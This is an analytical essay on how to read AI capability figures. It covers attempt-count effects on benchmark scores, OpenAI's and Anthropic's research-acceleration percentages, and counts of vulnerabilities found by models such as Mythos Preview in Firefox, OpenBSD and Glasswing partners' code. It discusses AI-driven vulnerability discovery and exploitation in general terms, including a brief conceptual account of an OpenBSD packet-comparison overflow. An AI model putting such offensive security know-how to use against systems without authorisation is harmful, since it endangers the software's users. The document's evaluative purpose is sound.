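A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task every time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails a task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could report either 30% or 83% for the same model on the same tasks.

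Some tasks are harder than others, so real attempts are not independent in that way. A model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest also scores 30% on one attempt, but more attempts won't raise its score. The table compares these two models with a third, which has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others.

| Model's chance of success per attempt | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
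|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 49% | 4% |
| 100% on three tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The best score to report depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. If success means passing a Lean check or producing a working exploit, a computer can discard the failures, and a user who can run five attempts gets the 83%. If a maintainer has to read all five patches to find the good one, the extra attempts may take more work than they save. For a job that must go right every time, such as changing a live database, the last column matters most.

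The same question applies to OpenAI's mathematics. Slashdot relays the company's statement that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every result. That is impressive, and at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result it was also cheap. By itself, though, it doesn't reveal how many times the model tried each problem. (The zeta function proof was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure and probably took far more computing.)

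### Research tasks at OpenAI

Nobody has a fixed list of tasks, like SWE-bench Verified, that resembles the daily work of AI researchers, so developers have begun to measure the work itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

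These figures are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task will probably do it personally, so the task isn't counted. Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) shortens the finding to 46% of "multi-hour research jobs", which makes it sound as though agents could do nearly half of the research.

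The number of hours is also an estimate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the time bands, such as two to four hours, are based on how long a person is estimated to need. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, describes an AI classifier that reviewed the sessions, estimated how long a person would have taken and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The November figures presumably come from a similar method. If the classifier accepts work that a researcher would reject, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified often did, the success rate will be too high.

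OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could have a large effect on the success rate. For example, if the classifier labeled a third of the tasks uncertain and 46% of the rest successful, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% (if all the uncertain tasks failed) to 64% (if they all succeeded). OpenAI's September report doesn't give the share of sessions excluded.

Counting successes that needed human help makes an even bigger difference. In the six months before that report, agents had needed at least one intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, so a count of all successes would have been more than twice as high as a count of unaided ones. To its credit, OpenAI used the stricter measure for its headline figures in November.

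### A changing mix of tasks

The doubling from 23% to 46% could come from better agents, from a change in what researchers ask them to do, or from both. The Rundown AI raises this objection. For example, suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and neither rate changes. If 22% of the delegated tasks are easy in March, the overall success rate is about 23%. If 60% are easy by October because researchers have learned what agents are good at, the rate is 46%.

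The real success rates do differ that much between kinds of work. EconoTimes reports an October success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the activities that had grown most since January, measured by the amount of text agents produced. More monitoring would raise the overall rate even if the agents hadn't improved, provided enough of it falls within the two-to-four-hour band.

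However, the same report found that researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks over time. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the published figures would understate the improvement. A change in the mix seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, because in the example the share of easy tasks had to almost triple within seven months. But the figures don't show how much of the increase would remain if the mix were held constant.

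One solution is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

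Participants couldn't choose their task, so a change in what people delegate can't have caused that difference, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the better programmers all got the newer model. But the result covers a single task in a small pilot. Speeding up a program is also unusually easy to measure, and it may suit agents better than deciding which experiment to run. OpenAI's figures cover a far wider range of real work but are much harder to interpret.

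### Shares of research and shares of code

Anthropic's published percentage looks similar to OpenAI's but measures something else. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

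OpenAI's 46% is a success rate among delegated tasks, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of the company's research and development. An agent that succeeds at everything it is given, but gets only a tenth of the work, would score 100% on the first measure and at most 10% on the second. Anthropic's definition also allows more human help. So the two numbers can't show which company's agents are better.

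The share of code written by AI is the most common figure of this kind and probably the least informative. Google published two versions of it in 2024. In June, its engineers reported that AI completed 50% of code characters, counting accepted suggestions against what people typed and excluding pasted text. In October, chief executive Sundar Pichai put the share of new code generated by AI at more than a quarter. The higher figure came first, so progress can't explain the difference. Either share also goes up if the AI writes 50 lines where a person would have written ten. OpenAI's September report acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to relate to research progress, because the work AI can't do takes up more and more of researchers' time. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, AI's share of the code will be 100%, but the project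 will go only about 1.4 times as fast.

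## What a count says about a model's ability

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and in April Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with 271. These counts show that the newer model is about twelve times as good at finding flaws only if both models searched the same code with the same effort and the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools, divides up the work and filters the output), and if both counts used the same rule. The older model must also have been unable to find most of the extra flaws even when given the same opportunity.

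If one of these conditions fails, the newer model may still be better, but the ratio between the two counts no longer measures by how much.

### Findings and effort

Suppose a program contains N flaws, and each run of a model has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The chance that k independent runs all miss a given flaw is (1 − p)^k, so k runs will find N(1 − (1 − p)^k) flaws on average. The table shows this average for a program with 1,000 flaws.

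| Runs | Weaker model (p = 0.01) | Stronger model (p = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 263 |
| 30 | 260 | 599 |
| 100 | 634 | 952 |
| 300 | 951 | 1,000 |

The weaker model finds about 260 flaws in 30 runs, and the stronger one finds about 263 in ten. These totals alone make the models look equally good, although the stronger one is three times as likely to find any given flaw in each run. Giving both models the same number of runs helps, but the ratio of their totals still shrinks from 2.7 at ten runs to almost 1 at 300, because by then both have found nearly all the flaws.

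Real searches take many runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost just under $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old crash bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old bug cost less than $50. But Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair price is the cost of the whole search.

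Hacktron, which sells an automated code scanner, measured p, the chance that a single run finds a given flaw, for eight models. Its test used two flaws that its own researchers had found in oauth2-proxy, a program that handles logins for websites. Claude Opus 4.6 found one of the flaws in all seven of its runs, at about $79 per run. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, found the same flaw in one run out of ten, at about $2.80 per run. At that rate, 20 runs of the small model would have an 88% chance of finding the flaw and cost about $56 in total.

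That makes the small model look cheaper, but 20 runs would also produce around 1,560 reports, compared with 260 from one run of Opus 4.6, and Hacktron's costs don't include sorting through them. One success in ten is also very little data, so the small model's true chance of success could be under 1% or over 40%.

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and that the runs are independent, but neither is true in practice. One of Hacktron's flaws is dangerous only when oauth2-proxy works alongside another server. A model without information about that setup would classify the code as harmless, which follows from the information it had. Repeating the run with the same incomplete prompt would mostly produce the same mistake.

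Suppose instead that the weaker model has a 2% chance of finding each of 500 flaws and no chance of finding the other 500. Its average is still 1%, and after 30 runs it has found 227 flaws, not far from the 260 in the table. After 300 runs it has found about 499 instead of 951, and further runs would find almost nothing new. A stronger model that could find the other 500 would be able to do something the weaker model can't do on any budget. People probably mean this kind of difference when they call a new model a leap forward, but a total doesn't show whether it came from a new ability or a larger budget.

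### The rise in serious CVE records

Epoch AI looked for such a leap in public CVE records from 21 notable organisations. The number of high- and critical-severity records was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise began when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

Spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. In the effort model, a company that raises its runs of the weaker model from ten to 50 will find about four times as many flaws. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the spike doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

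The number of CVE records also depends on disclosure delays and counting rules. Mozilla, for example, put its 271 bugs into three records, so discoveries may have risen more than the number of records.

Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and sorting serious flaws from minor ones. Part of its evidence was that Mythos Preview found only one confirmed vulnerability in curl after other AI tools had already checked the code. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because people later found more flaws in curl, so the earlier tools can't have found everything.

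The evidence on building exploits is firmer. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some critics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI says this is partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks where both models were close to the maximum score. The seven-month figure also has weaknesses, since much of the lead comes from a handful of benchmarks, one of which Anthropic built. Still, even the low end of the interval puts the model ahead of the trend.

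### Why a fixed list supports more

The exploit results are firmer evidence, mainly because each benchmark has a fixed number of test cases. ExploitBench, for instance, has 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic says that every model runs in the same harness for up to 300 turns, and that a program checks which of 16 steps towards full control the model has achieved.

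A model loses points in ExploitBench when it fails on a flaw, whereas a tally of discoveries doesn't record failures. The list of flaws is fixed at 41, so a developer can't raise the score by searching more code. Comparing models this way removes most of the alternative explanations for a higher score, though it is imperfect because 300 turns of a large model cost more than 300 turns of a small one.

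Choosing a denominator takes some judgement even when a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 flaws, but its creators estimated that an attacker could fully exploit only 60% to 70% of them under the test's conditions. Epoch AI therefore treated about 584 successes as a perfect score. A model with 292 successes would score 33% on the full list but 50% on Epoch AI's adjusted scale.

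A list like this is much harder to make for discovery. *SWE-Test* (2026), which presents a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, argues that nobody can list all the flaws in a real program, so a score against the known ones is biased. A model that finds a real flaw missing from the list gets no credit, and the scorer may even count the finding as a false alarm. The benchmark instead has an agent find an input that makes a program take a specified branch in its code. This task has a definite answer, but it tests only one of the skills that discovery requires.

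A fixed list also doesn't help if the models are tested under different conditions. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* placed Mythos 15th out of 17 at finding known cases of one flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. An older Claude model found 69% more of these cases than Mythos, with the same precision. However, Mythos ran inside a product that searches for many kinds of flaws at once, so its rank doesn't measure the model alone. Semgrep also used a language model to judge Mythos's answers but exact matching to judge the others.

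### From 22 Firefox bugs to 271

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff found the first 22 vulnerabilities. They ran Opus 4.6 for two weeks, first on Firefox's JavaScript engine and then on other parts of the browser. The search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. Of these, 22 were vulnerabilities of high or moderate severity, including 14 that Mozilla rated high.

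The counting rule explains little of the increase. Excluding the 11 low-severity bugs from the April total leaves 260, about twelve times the earlier total of 22. If only high-severity bugs are counted, the number rose about thirteenfold, from 14 to 180.

The effort and the harness both changed, though. After fixing the bugs Anthropic had sent, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. The harness let the model write and run test cases to check suspected bugs. Mozilla later spread the work over many virtual machines, each searching a particular file for bugs, and engineers who knew the code adjusted the system as reports came in. Mozilla began with Opus 4.6 and found what it called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities before it switched to Mythos Preview.

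Mozilla has not said what the search cost. Hacktron guessed at least $100,000 in tokens and admitted that this was speculation.

The newer model, Mythos Preview, searched Firefox after Mozilla had fixed most of the bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, which were presumably among the easier ones. Mythos Preview would probably have found more bugs in the original code.

In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin tries to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Firefox received about 25 security fixes a month in 2025. The number rose to about 65 in February and March, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with its new harness. Mythos Preview then accounted for 271 in April. Wiblin concludes that the harness and the model were both large, independent factors.

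That is plausible, but the monthly figures can't establish it. The February and March fixes include bugs from Anthropic's own search, which didn't use Mozilla's harness. Mozilla was also still developing the harness and expanding the search.

The April figures allow a better comparison, because several models ran in the same system. Mozilla's rough breakdown implies that Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs fixed that month and other models about 37, a ratio of about eight to one. If Mozilla moved most of its machines to the new model as soon as it could, as would have been sensible, part of that gap comes from Mythos Preview having had more runs. Mythos Preview was very probably the better bug finder, but telling whether it was twice as good or eight times as good requires knowing how many runs each model had.

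### Small models and the showcased flaws

AISLE, which sells a competing AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of what Anthropic had presented as new. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, describes taking flaws from Anthropic's announcement, isolating the relevant code and showing it to eight models. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

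The OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenBSD compares the sequence numbers of network packets by subtracting one from the other, and if the two are far enough apart, the result overflows. The system then treats a number as both below one limit and above a higher one, and it crashes. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified every step of this failure, while another, Qwen3 32B, classified the code as robust.

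After Fort published these results, a reader noticed that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in repaired code. Fort then ran each model three times on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe every time, but three other models raised a false alarm every time. A model that calls both versions vulnerable hasn't told them apart, so the score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it sounds.

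False alarms matter even more in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them vulnerable, and a model always flags the vulnerable one but also flags 20% of the safe ones. It will produce about 2,000 false alarms for one real flaw. Fort describes the results as an upper bound because the models received the right function and sometimes a hint, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. He argues that a good harness would narrow the search in much the same way.

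Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing helps by giving five models either the whole file containing a flaw or only the vulnerable function, with eight runs in each case. For three of the models, the table shows how often the main finding included an important part of how the flaw works. For FreeBSD, that part was how an attacker gets past a length check. For OpenBSD, it was at least two of the three conditions for the crash.

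| Flaw and model | Whole file | Vulnerable function only |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| FreeBSD, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| OpenBSD, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

So recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it, and even the whole-file test helped the models by giving them the right file. But Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview, and eight failures are not many. A model with a 30% chance of finding the bug on each run would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time, and one with a 10% chance would do so 43% of the time. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and the older models might have found the same bug with that many.

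Other researchers have tried to reproduce Anthropic's examples. Vidoc Security gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 the code in standardised chunks and concluded that public models already had the relevant abilities. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, describes a blind test in which models search unpatched code for nine bugs that Mythos Preview had found.

All of these tests start from flaws that Mythos Preview already found, so it would get a perfect score. Another model can at best tie. A fair test would also include flaws that other models had found first, to see how many Mythos Preview missed.

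AISLE's better evidence is its own record of discoveries. Fort reports that since mid-2025 its system had found more than 180 flaws with CVE numbers in over 30 projects, including all 12 that OpenSSL fixed in one security release. So earlier models in a good harness could find serious flaws in well-tested code. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* goes further and claims that the system matches Mythos at finding unknown flaws. That comparison has the same problem as Anthropic's counts, because the two systems searched different code for different lengths of time.

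### The model, the harness and the people

Cloudflare ran several models in one harness. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Cloudflare, 2026) estimates that a single agent can usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line program. The harness therefore runs around fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of attack in one area. Other agents try to disprove the results, and the harness merges reports with the same root cause.

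When Cloudflare ran other leading models in this harness, the models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop there, while Mythos Preview went on to combine several bugs into a working attack. Cloudflare gives no figures and, as a Glasswing partner, isn't neutral, but its account fits Epoch AI's finding that the larger improvement was in exploitation.

An elaborate harness isn't always better. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own implicit rules, usually without crashing. The simplest methods worked best, so for that kind of bug, more of the result may be due to the model itself.

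A count of confirmed memory errors depends partly on older tools. AddressSanitizer, a program that detects illegal uses of memory, can immediately confirm whether a suspected error is real. Carlini and colleagues credit it with ensuring that all 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla were genuine. An agent that can run such a tool will have a far lower false-positive rate than the same model without it.

Skilled people also contribute to the results. In Hacktron's test, a researcher used the model to find the two flaws, spending about $200 on tokens and one to two days on the work, and told it to think about unusual server configurations. Hacktron later got its automated system to find both for about $12, but by then its developers knew the flaws existed. During the first Firefox search, Mozilla's staff told Anthropic which kinds of findings were worth reporting.

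There may be no correct way to divide the credit between a model and its harness. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws with its old model and old harness, 50 after changing only the model, 60 after changing only the harness, and 270 after changing both. The new model adds 30 flaws if the company upgrades it first, but 210 if it upgrades the harness first. Both figures are right, and they differ because each upgrade makes the other more useful. A developer who wanted to show what its model contributed would have to publish all four counts.

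### When two finders report the same flaw

Garrity noticed that Anthropic had reported an OpenSSL flaw well after AISLE had found it and supplied a fix. If the two worked independently, both have shown they can find the flaw. But it is no longer evidence that Anthropic's model can find things other systems miss, and the second report didn't make anyone safer.

The overlap between two finders' reports can be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one finder reports 200 flaws and another reports 150, with 30 in common. The first finder has caught 30 of the second's 150, or 20%. If the flaws the second finder reported are a fair sample of all the flaws in the program, the first has caught about 20% of the total, so the program has about 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 flaws. Together the two have found 320, which leaves about 680. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking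 the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is too low if both finders miss the same kinds of flaws. If the program contained 3,000 flaws and neither finder could detect 2,000 of them, the calculation would still give 1,000. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find also lower the estimate, because they increase the overlap. AI models learn from much of the same text and code, so both problems are likely.

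Conversely, the estimate is too high when the finders search different places. If one concentrated on network code and the other on image files, they might have only ten flaws in common, and the estimate would rise to 3,000. The result also depends on the rule for counting flaws.

In November, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the security company Echo had run Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects, with the same harness and the same checks. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

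If all three models had the same chance of finding each issue, these numbers would imply a chance of about one in six and a total of about 288 issues, more than half of which no model had found. But false alarms can greatly inflate this estimate, because usually only one model reports each of them. If 40 of the 100 issues reported by only one model were false alarms, the estimated total would drop to about 142.

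Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a flaw. In one case, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol found it but treated it as documented behaviour. Echo eventually rated it low.

Echo concludes from the small overlap that different models find different weaknesses. SRLabs, a security consultancy, reached a similar conclusion after testing four models on two codebases, where the combined findings far exceeded those of any one model. That may be right, but the same model can also find different things each time it runs. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and considers the variation between runs more useful to know about than the models' ranking. If two runs of one model overlap as little as two runs of different models, the choice of model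 explains little of the small overlap in Echo's test.

### Old and new models on the same code

A direct test would give an old and a new model the same version of the same code, before anyone had fixed the flaws that either of them found. Each model would have the same budget in dollars and enough repeated runs to show how much its results vary. Both would use the same harness, and ideally each would also use the harness that suits it best, since a shared one may favour the model it was built for. Reviewers would then judge all the findings together by one counting rule, without knowing which model produced each one.

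The most useful result would be a curve for each model showing the number of confirmed flaws at each level of spending. If the older model's curve kept rising towards the newer one's, the newer model's main advantage would be finding flaws for less money. If it levelled off far below, the newer model would be finding flaws that the older one couldn't.

No published trial seems to meet all of these conditions, but Anthropic has run one that meets some of them. Carlini and colleagues tested several Claude models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes widely used software. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts outside input. The researchers graded each run's worst crash from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program).

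| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Complete control (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

With the same code and number of runs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes. That is a real improvement, but far smaller than the twelvefold increase in Firefox.

However, the same number of runs costs several times as much with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. Suppose five runs of Opus 4.6 cost the same as one run of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 caused a minor crash at just under 4% of the entry points. If its runs were independent, five runs would cause minor crashes at about 17% of the entry points, or around 1,200, which is twice the total for Mythos Preview. If the same entry points crashed every time, the total would stay at about 260. Anthropic would need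 to publish repeated runs to show how much the crashes overlap.

The level 5 results are harder to explain by cost. Opus 4.6 never got complete control in about 7,000 attempts and got past level 2 only once, so it would probably still be behind with five times as many attempts. Anthropic also tested its own models without blind review, and the number of crashes may not match the number of separate flaws.

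The gap between neighbouring models may be smaller. Epoch AI reports crash rates of 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 80% for Mythos 5 on an OSS-Fuzz benchmark from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's rate was only about a quarter higher than Opus 4.8's. The conditions must have been very different from those of the earlier test, since Mythos Preview caused crashes at less than a tenth of the entry points there.

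Of the tests run by outsiders, Echo's comes closest to a controlled comparison. It used the same code, harness and checking for all three models, but the models were all recent and the spending was very unequal. According to Mitchell, Mythos 5.1 produced the most validated findings overall and cost $303, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Echo could have run GPT-5.6 Sol ten times for what it spent on Mythos 5.1, and because findings vary so much between runs, that might well have changed which model came first.

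## What labs and their partners report about themselves

On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported Anthropic's new count of security issues fixed in its own systems. Anthropic owns those systems, decides what an "issue" is and employs the people who do the counting. The figure may well be right, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

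A first-party report is published by the company that made the model. A partner report comes from an organisation that received access, credits or money from that company, such as Palo Alto Networks' account of what Mythos Preview found in its products. The six security firms that check the candidate vulnerabilities Anthropic finds in open-source code don't fit either description exactly. They didn't make the model and have no code of their own at stake, but Anthropic chose them and presumably pays them. An independent evaluator has no stake in the result and can publish whatever it finds. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview comes close to being independent, though it relied heavily on what Anthropic and its partners had made public.

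Anthropic uses the word "independent" more loosely. In its May update, it describes both the six review firms and XBOW as independent. XBOW is a start-up that sells AI-powered penetration testing (attacks that a client commissions on its own systems), and it had early access to the model. Anthropic doesn't own any of these firms, but a reader could easily take "independent" to mean that the firms had nothing to gain.

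A lab may also publish a partner's count. The figure of 2,000 bugs at Cloudflare comes from Anthropic's update. Cloudflare's own account, published four days earlier, describes running the model on more than fifty of its code repositories but gives no total. For the October figure of 129,000 vulnerabilities, partners found and counted the flaws, and Anthropic surveyed the partners, added up their answers and published the sum. Mistakes could have entered at either step.

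### Who gains from a large count

Almost everyone who has published a figure about Glasswing has something to sell, including the critics.

| Who | Reasons to prefer a high count | Reasons to prefer a low count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales, investment, support for restricting the model | Embarrassment if partners or maintainers contradict it |
| Partners | Continued access, sales of security services | Flaws in their products worry customers |
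| Review firms | More work from Anthropic | Damage to their name if maintainers reject confirmed findings |
| Maintainers | Free scans and donations | Every accepted flaw means work and bad publicity |
| VulnCheck | More demand for help in sorting flaws | Attention for its criticism of Anthropic |
| AISLE | AI flaw-finders in general look useful | Mythos looks less special next to AISLE's system |

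Anthropic has gained the most so far. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) concludes that Anthropic raised both the perceived threat and its own stature by the way it presented the model and by inviting selected firms to test it. The 129,000 figure was part of a sales announcement, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which invites "interested customers" to apply for models with fewer safeguards.

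Some partners have a financial interest in Anthropic beyond the free credits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in the company or agreed to, and all three sell Claude through their cloud services. Others build products on Claude. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026) announced in August that Palo Alto Networks had added Claude Mythos 5 to a service for firms worried about AI-driven attacks. That service is easier to sell when customers believe such models are more dangerous.

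The critics' interests are less obvious. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes VulnCheck as a vendor of vulnerability prioritisation, which helps customers decide what to fix first. VulnCheck could therefore profit both from a large number of flaws and from the argument that few of them matter. Isaac Evans runs Semgrep, which sells its own code scanner. He told Insurance Journal that Mythos was "a real technical advance" but that what is known about its use in practice didn't justify the wider reaction.

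None of this shows that anyone misreported anything. Nearly all the reporters have motives, so it is more useful to ask how much freedom each had to choose the number.

### From ten thousand to 129,000

Anthropic's two totals for the programme look like a thirteenfold increase in less than five months, but they measure different things.

| | May total | October total |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 10,000 | At least 129,000 |
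| Severity | High and critical only | Any |
| Period | About the first month | April to July |
| Source | About 50 partners | A survey of some partners |
| Anthropic's description | "found" | "verified" |

Even the May total is slightly ambiguous. Anthropic opens the update by crediting the ten thousand to "we and our approximately 50 partners", but a few paragraphs later credits them to the partners alone. The difference could be large, because Anthropic's own scanning had by then produced 6,202 open-source candidates that Claude rated high or critical. The total probably covers only the partners' findings, since Anthropic described it that way again in June when it expanded the programme.

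A fairer comparison would use only serious flaws. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the October total for these at more than 33,000, including some from Anthropic's own open-source scanning. By that count, the total roughly tripled while the period covered grew from one month to four and the number of partners grew from about 50 to about 200. Partners might have been finding serious flaws more slowly than at the start, but these figures can't show that, because the October survey left out some partners and the 33,000 covers only flaws that someone had rated "so far". The headline totals don't show a thirteenfold rise either.

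It is also unclear what "verified" means. Anthropic reported 5,500 verified vulnerabilities from its own scanning between April and October. Its outside firms had reviewed about 6,000 candidates by early October and confirmed 91% to 94% of them, or roughly 5,500 to 5,650. So in that part of the announcement, "verified" probably means a person reproduced the flaw and judged it real.

Claims Journal, The Hacker News and Todd don't report how the partners defined "verified" for their count of 129,000 flaws. One company might count only flaws that its engineers had reproduced. Another might have AI agents try to disprove each finding, as Cloudflare does, and count those the agents couldn't disprove. If half of the 129,000 had passed only an automated check and 30% of those were false, about 110,000 real flaws would still remain.

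A survey has to define "vulnerability", because a looser definition could affect the count far more. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner described real bugs, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities. If partners had counted every real bug and the same proportion held, the 129,000 would contain about 16,000 vulnerabilities. That is an extreme case, because the scanner had rated nearly all of the curl reports low severity, whereas about a quarter of the flaws in Anthropic's October figures were already rated high or critical.

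A total of 129,000 is plausible. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs by May, and 65 companies with as many would account for the whole total. Large technology companies also have far more engineers to check findings than the six outside firms in Anthropic's open-source effort, so it isn't surprising that they verified more flaws.

### "At least five times higher"

It isn't clear which number Anthropic expected to be at least five times higher. In The Hacker News's quotation, the remark comes directly after the figure of 33,000 serious flaws, and five times that would be 165,000. Claims Journal takes the remark to cover all the figures, in which case the partners' total would be at least 645,000. "Impact" could also mean something other than a number of flaws, such as the number of people the fixes protect. The correction shouldn't apply to Anthropic's own figure of 5,500, which didn't come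 from a survey of partners.

If the factor applies to the 129,000 and Glasswing had 200 partners, the partners who didn't answer would need to have found the number of flaws shown in the table, which depends on how many partners answered.

| Partners who answered | Average found by each | Average needed from each of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,450 | 2,867 |
| 40 | 3,225 | 3,225 |
| 100 | 1,290 | 5,160 |
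| 150 | 860 | 10,320 |

If 40 partners answered, the factor of five follows from assuming that the others found just as many flaws each. If 100 answered, the others would need to have found four times as many flaws each as those who replied, which is hard to believe. The press accounts of the announcement don't give the number of partners who answered.

Even with 40 answers, it is generous to assume that every partner found the same number of flaws. Anthropic added about 150 of the partners in June and required each to meet its security requirements before getting access, so they had at most two of the four months that the survey covers. If the 40 who answered were all original partners, the other ten original partners found just as many flaws on average, and the newcomers averaged half as many in half the time, the total would be about 403,000, or three times the reported figure.

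Partners who used the model heavily would also have had more to report and perhaps more interest in answering. But companies with alarming results could have preferred to keep quiet, which would bias the survey in the opposite direction. Anthropic can see how much each partner used the model, so it may have a better basis for its estimate than the survey. If the partners who answered accounted for only a tenth of the usage, a factor of five would look cautious. But the only reason it gave for the estimate was that the survey was incomplete. By itself, an incomplete survey can support "at least 129,000", provided that partners didn't count the same flaws twice, but not any higher minimum.

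According to Todd, fewer than half of the partners who took part in the survey disclosed how many of the flaws they had patched. A partner that had patched only 200 of 3,000 flaws, for example, would have had an obvious reason not to answer, so the fix rate among those who did answer is probably higher than average.

### More flaws than the whole CVE catalogue

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published worldwide in 2026 by 9 November. Glasswing's partners reported over a third more vulnerabilities than that in four months. Both numbers can be right only if most of the partners' vulnerabilities had no CVE record of their own by that date.

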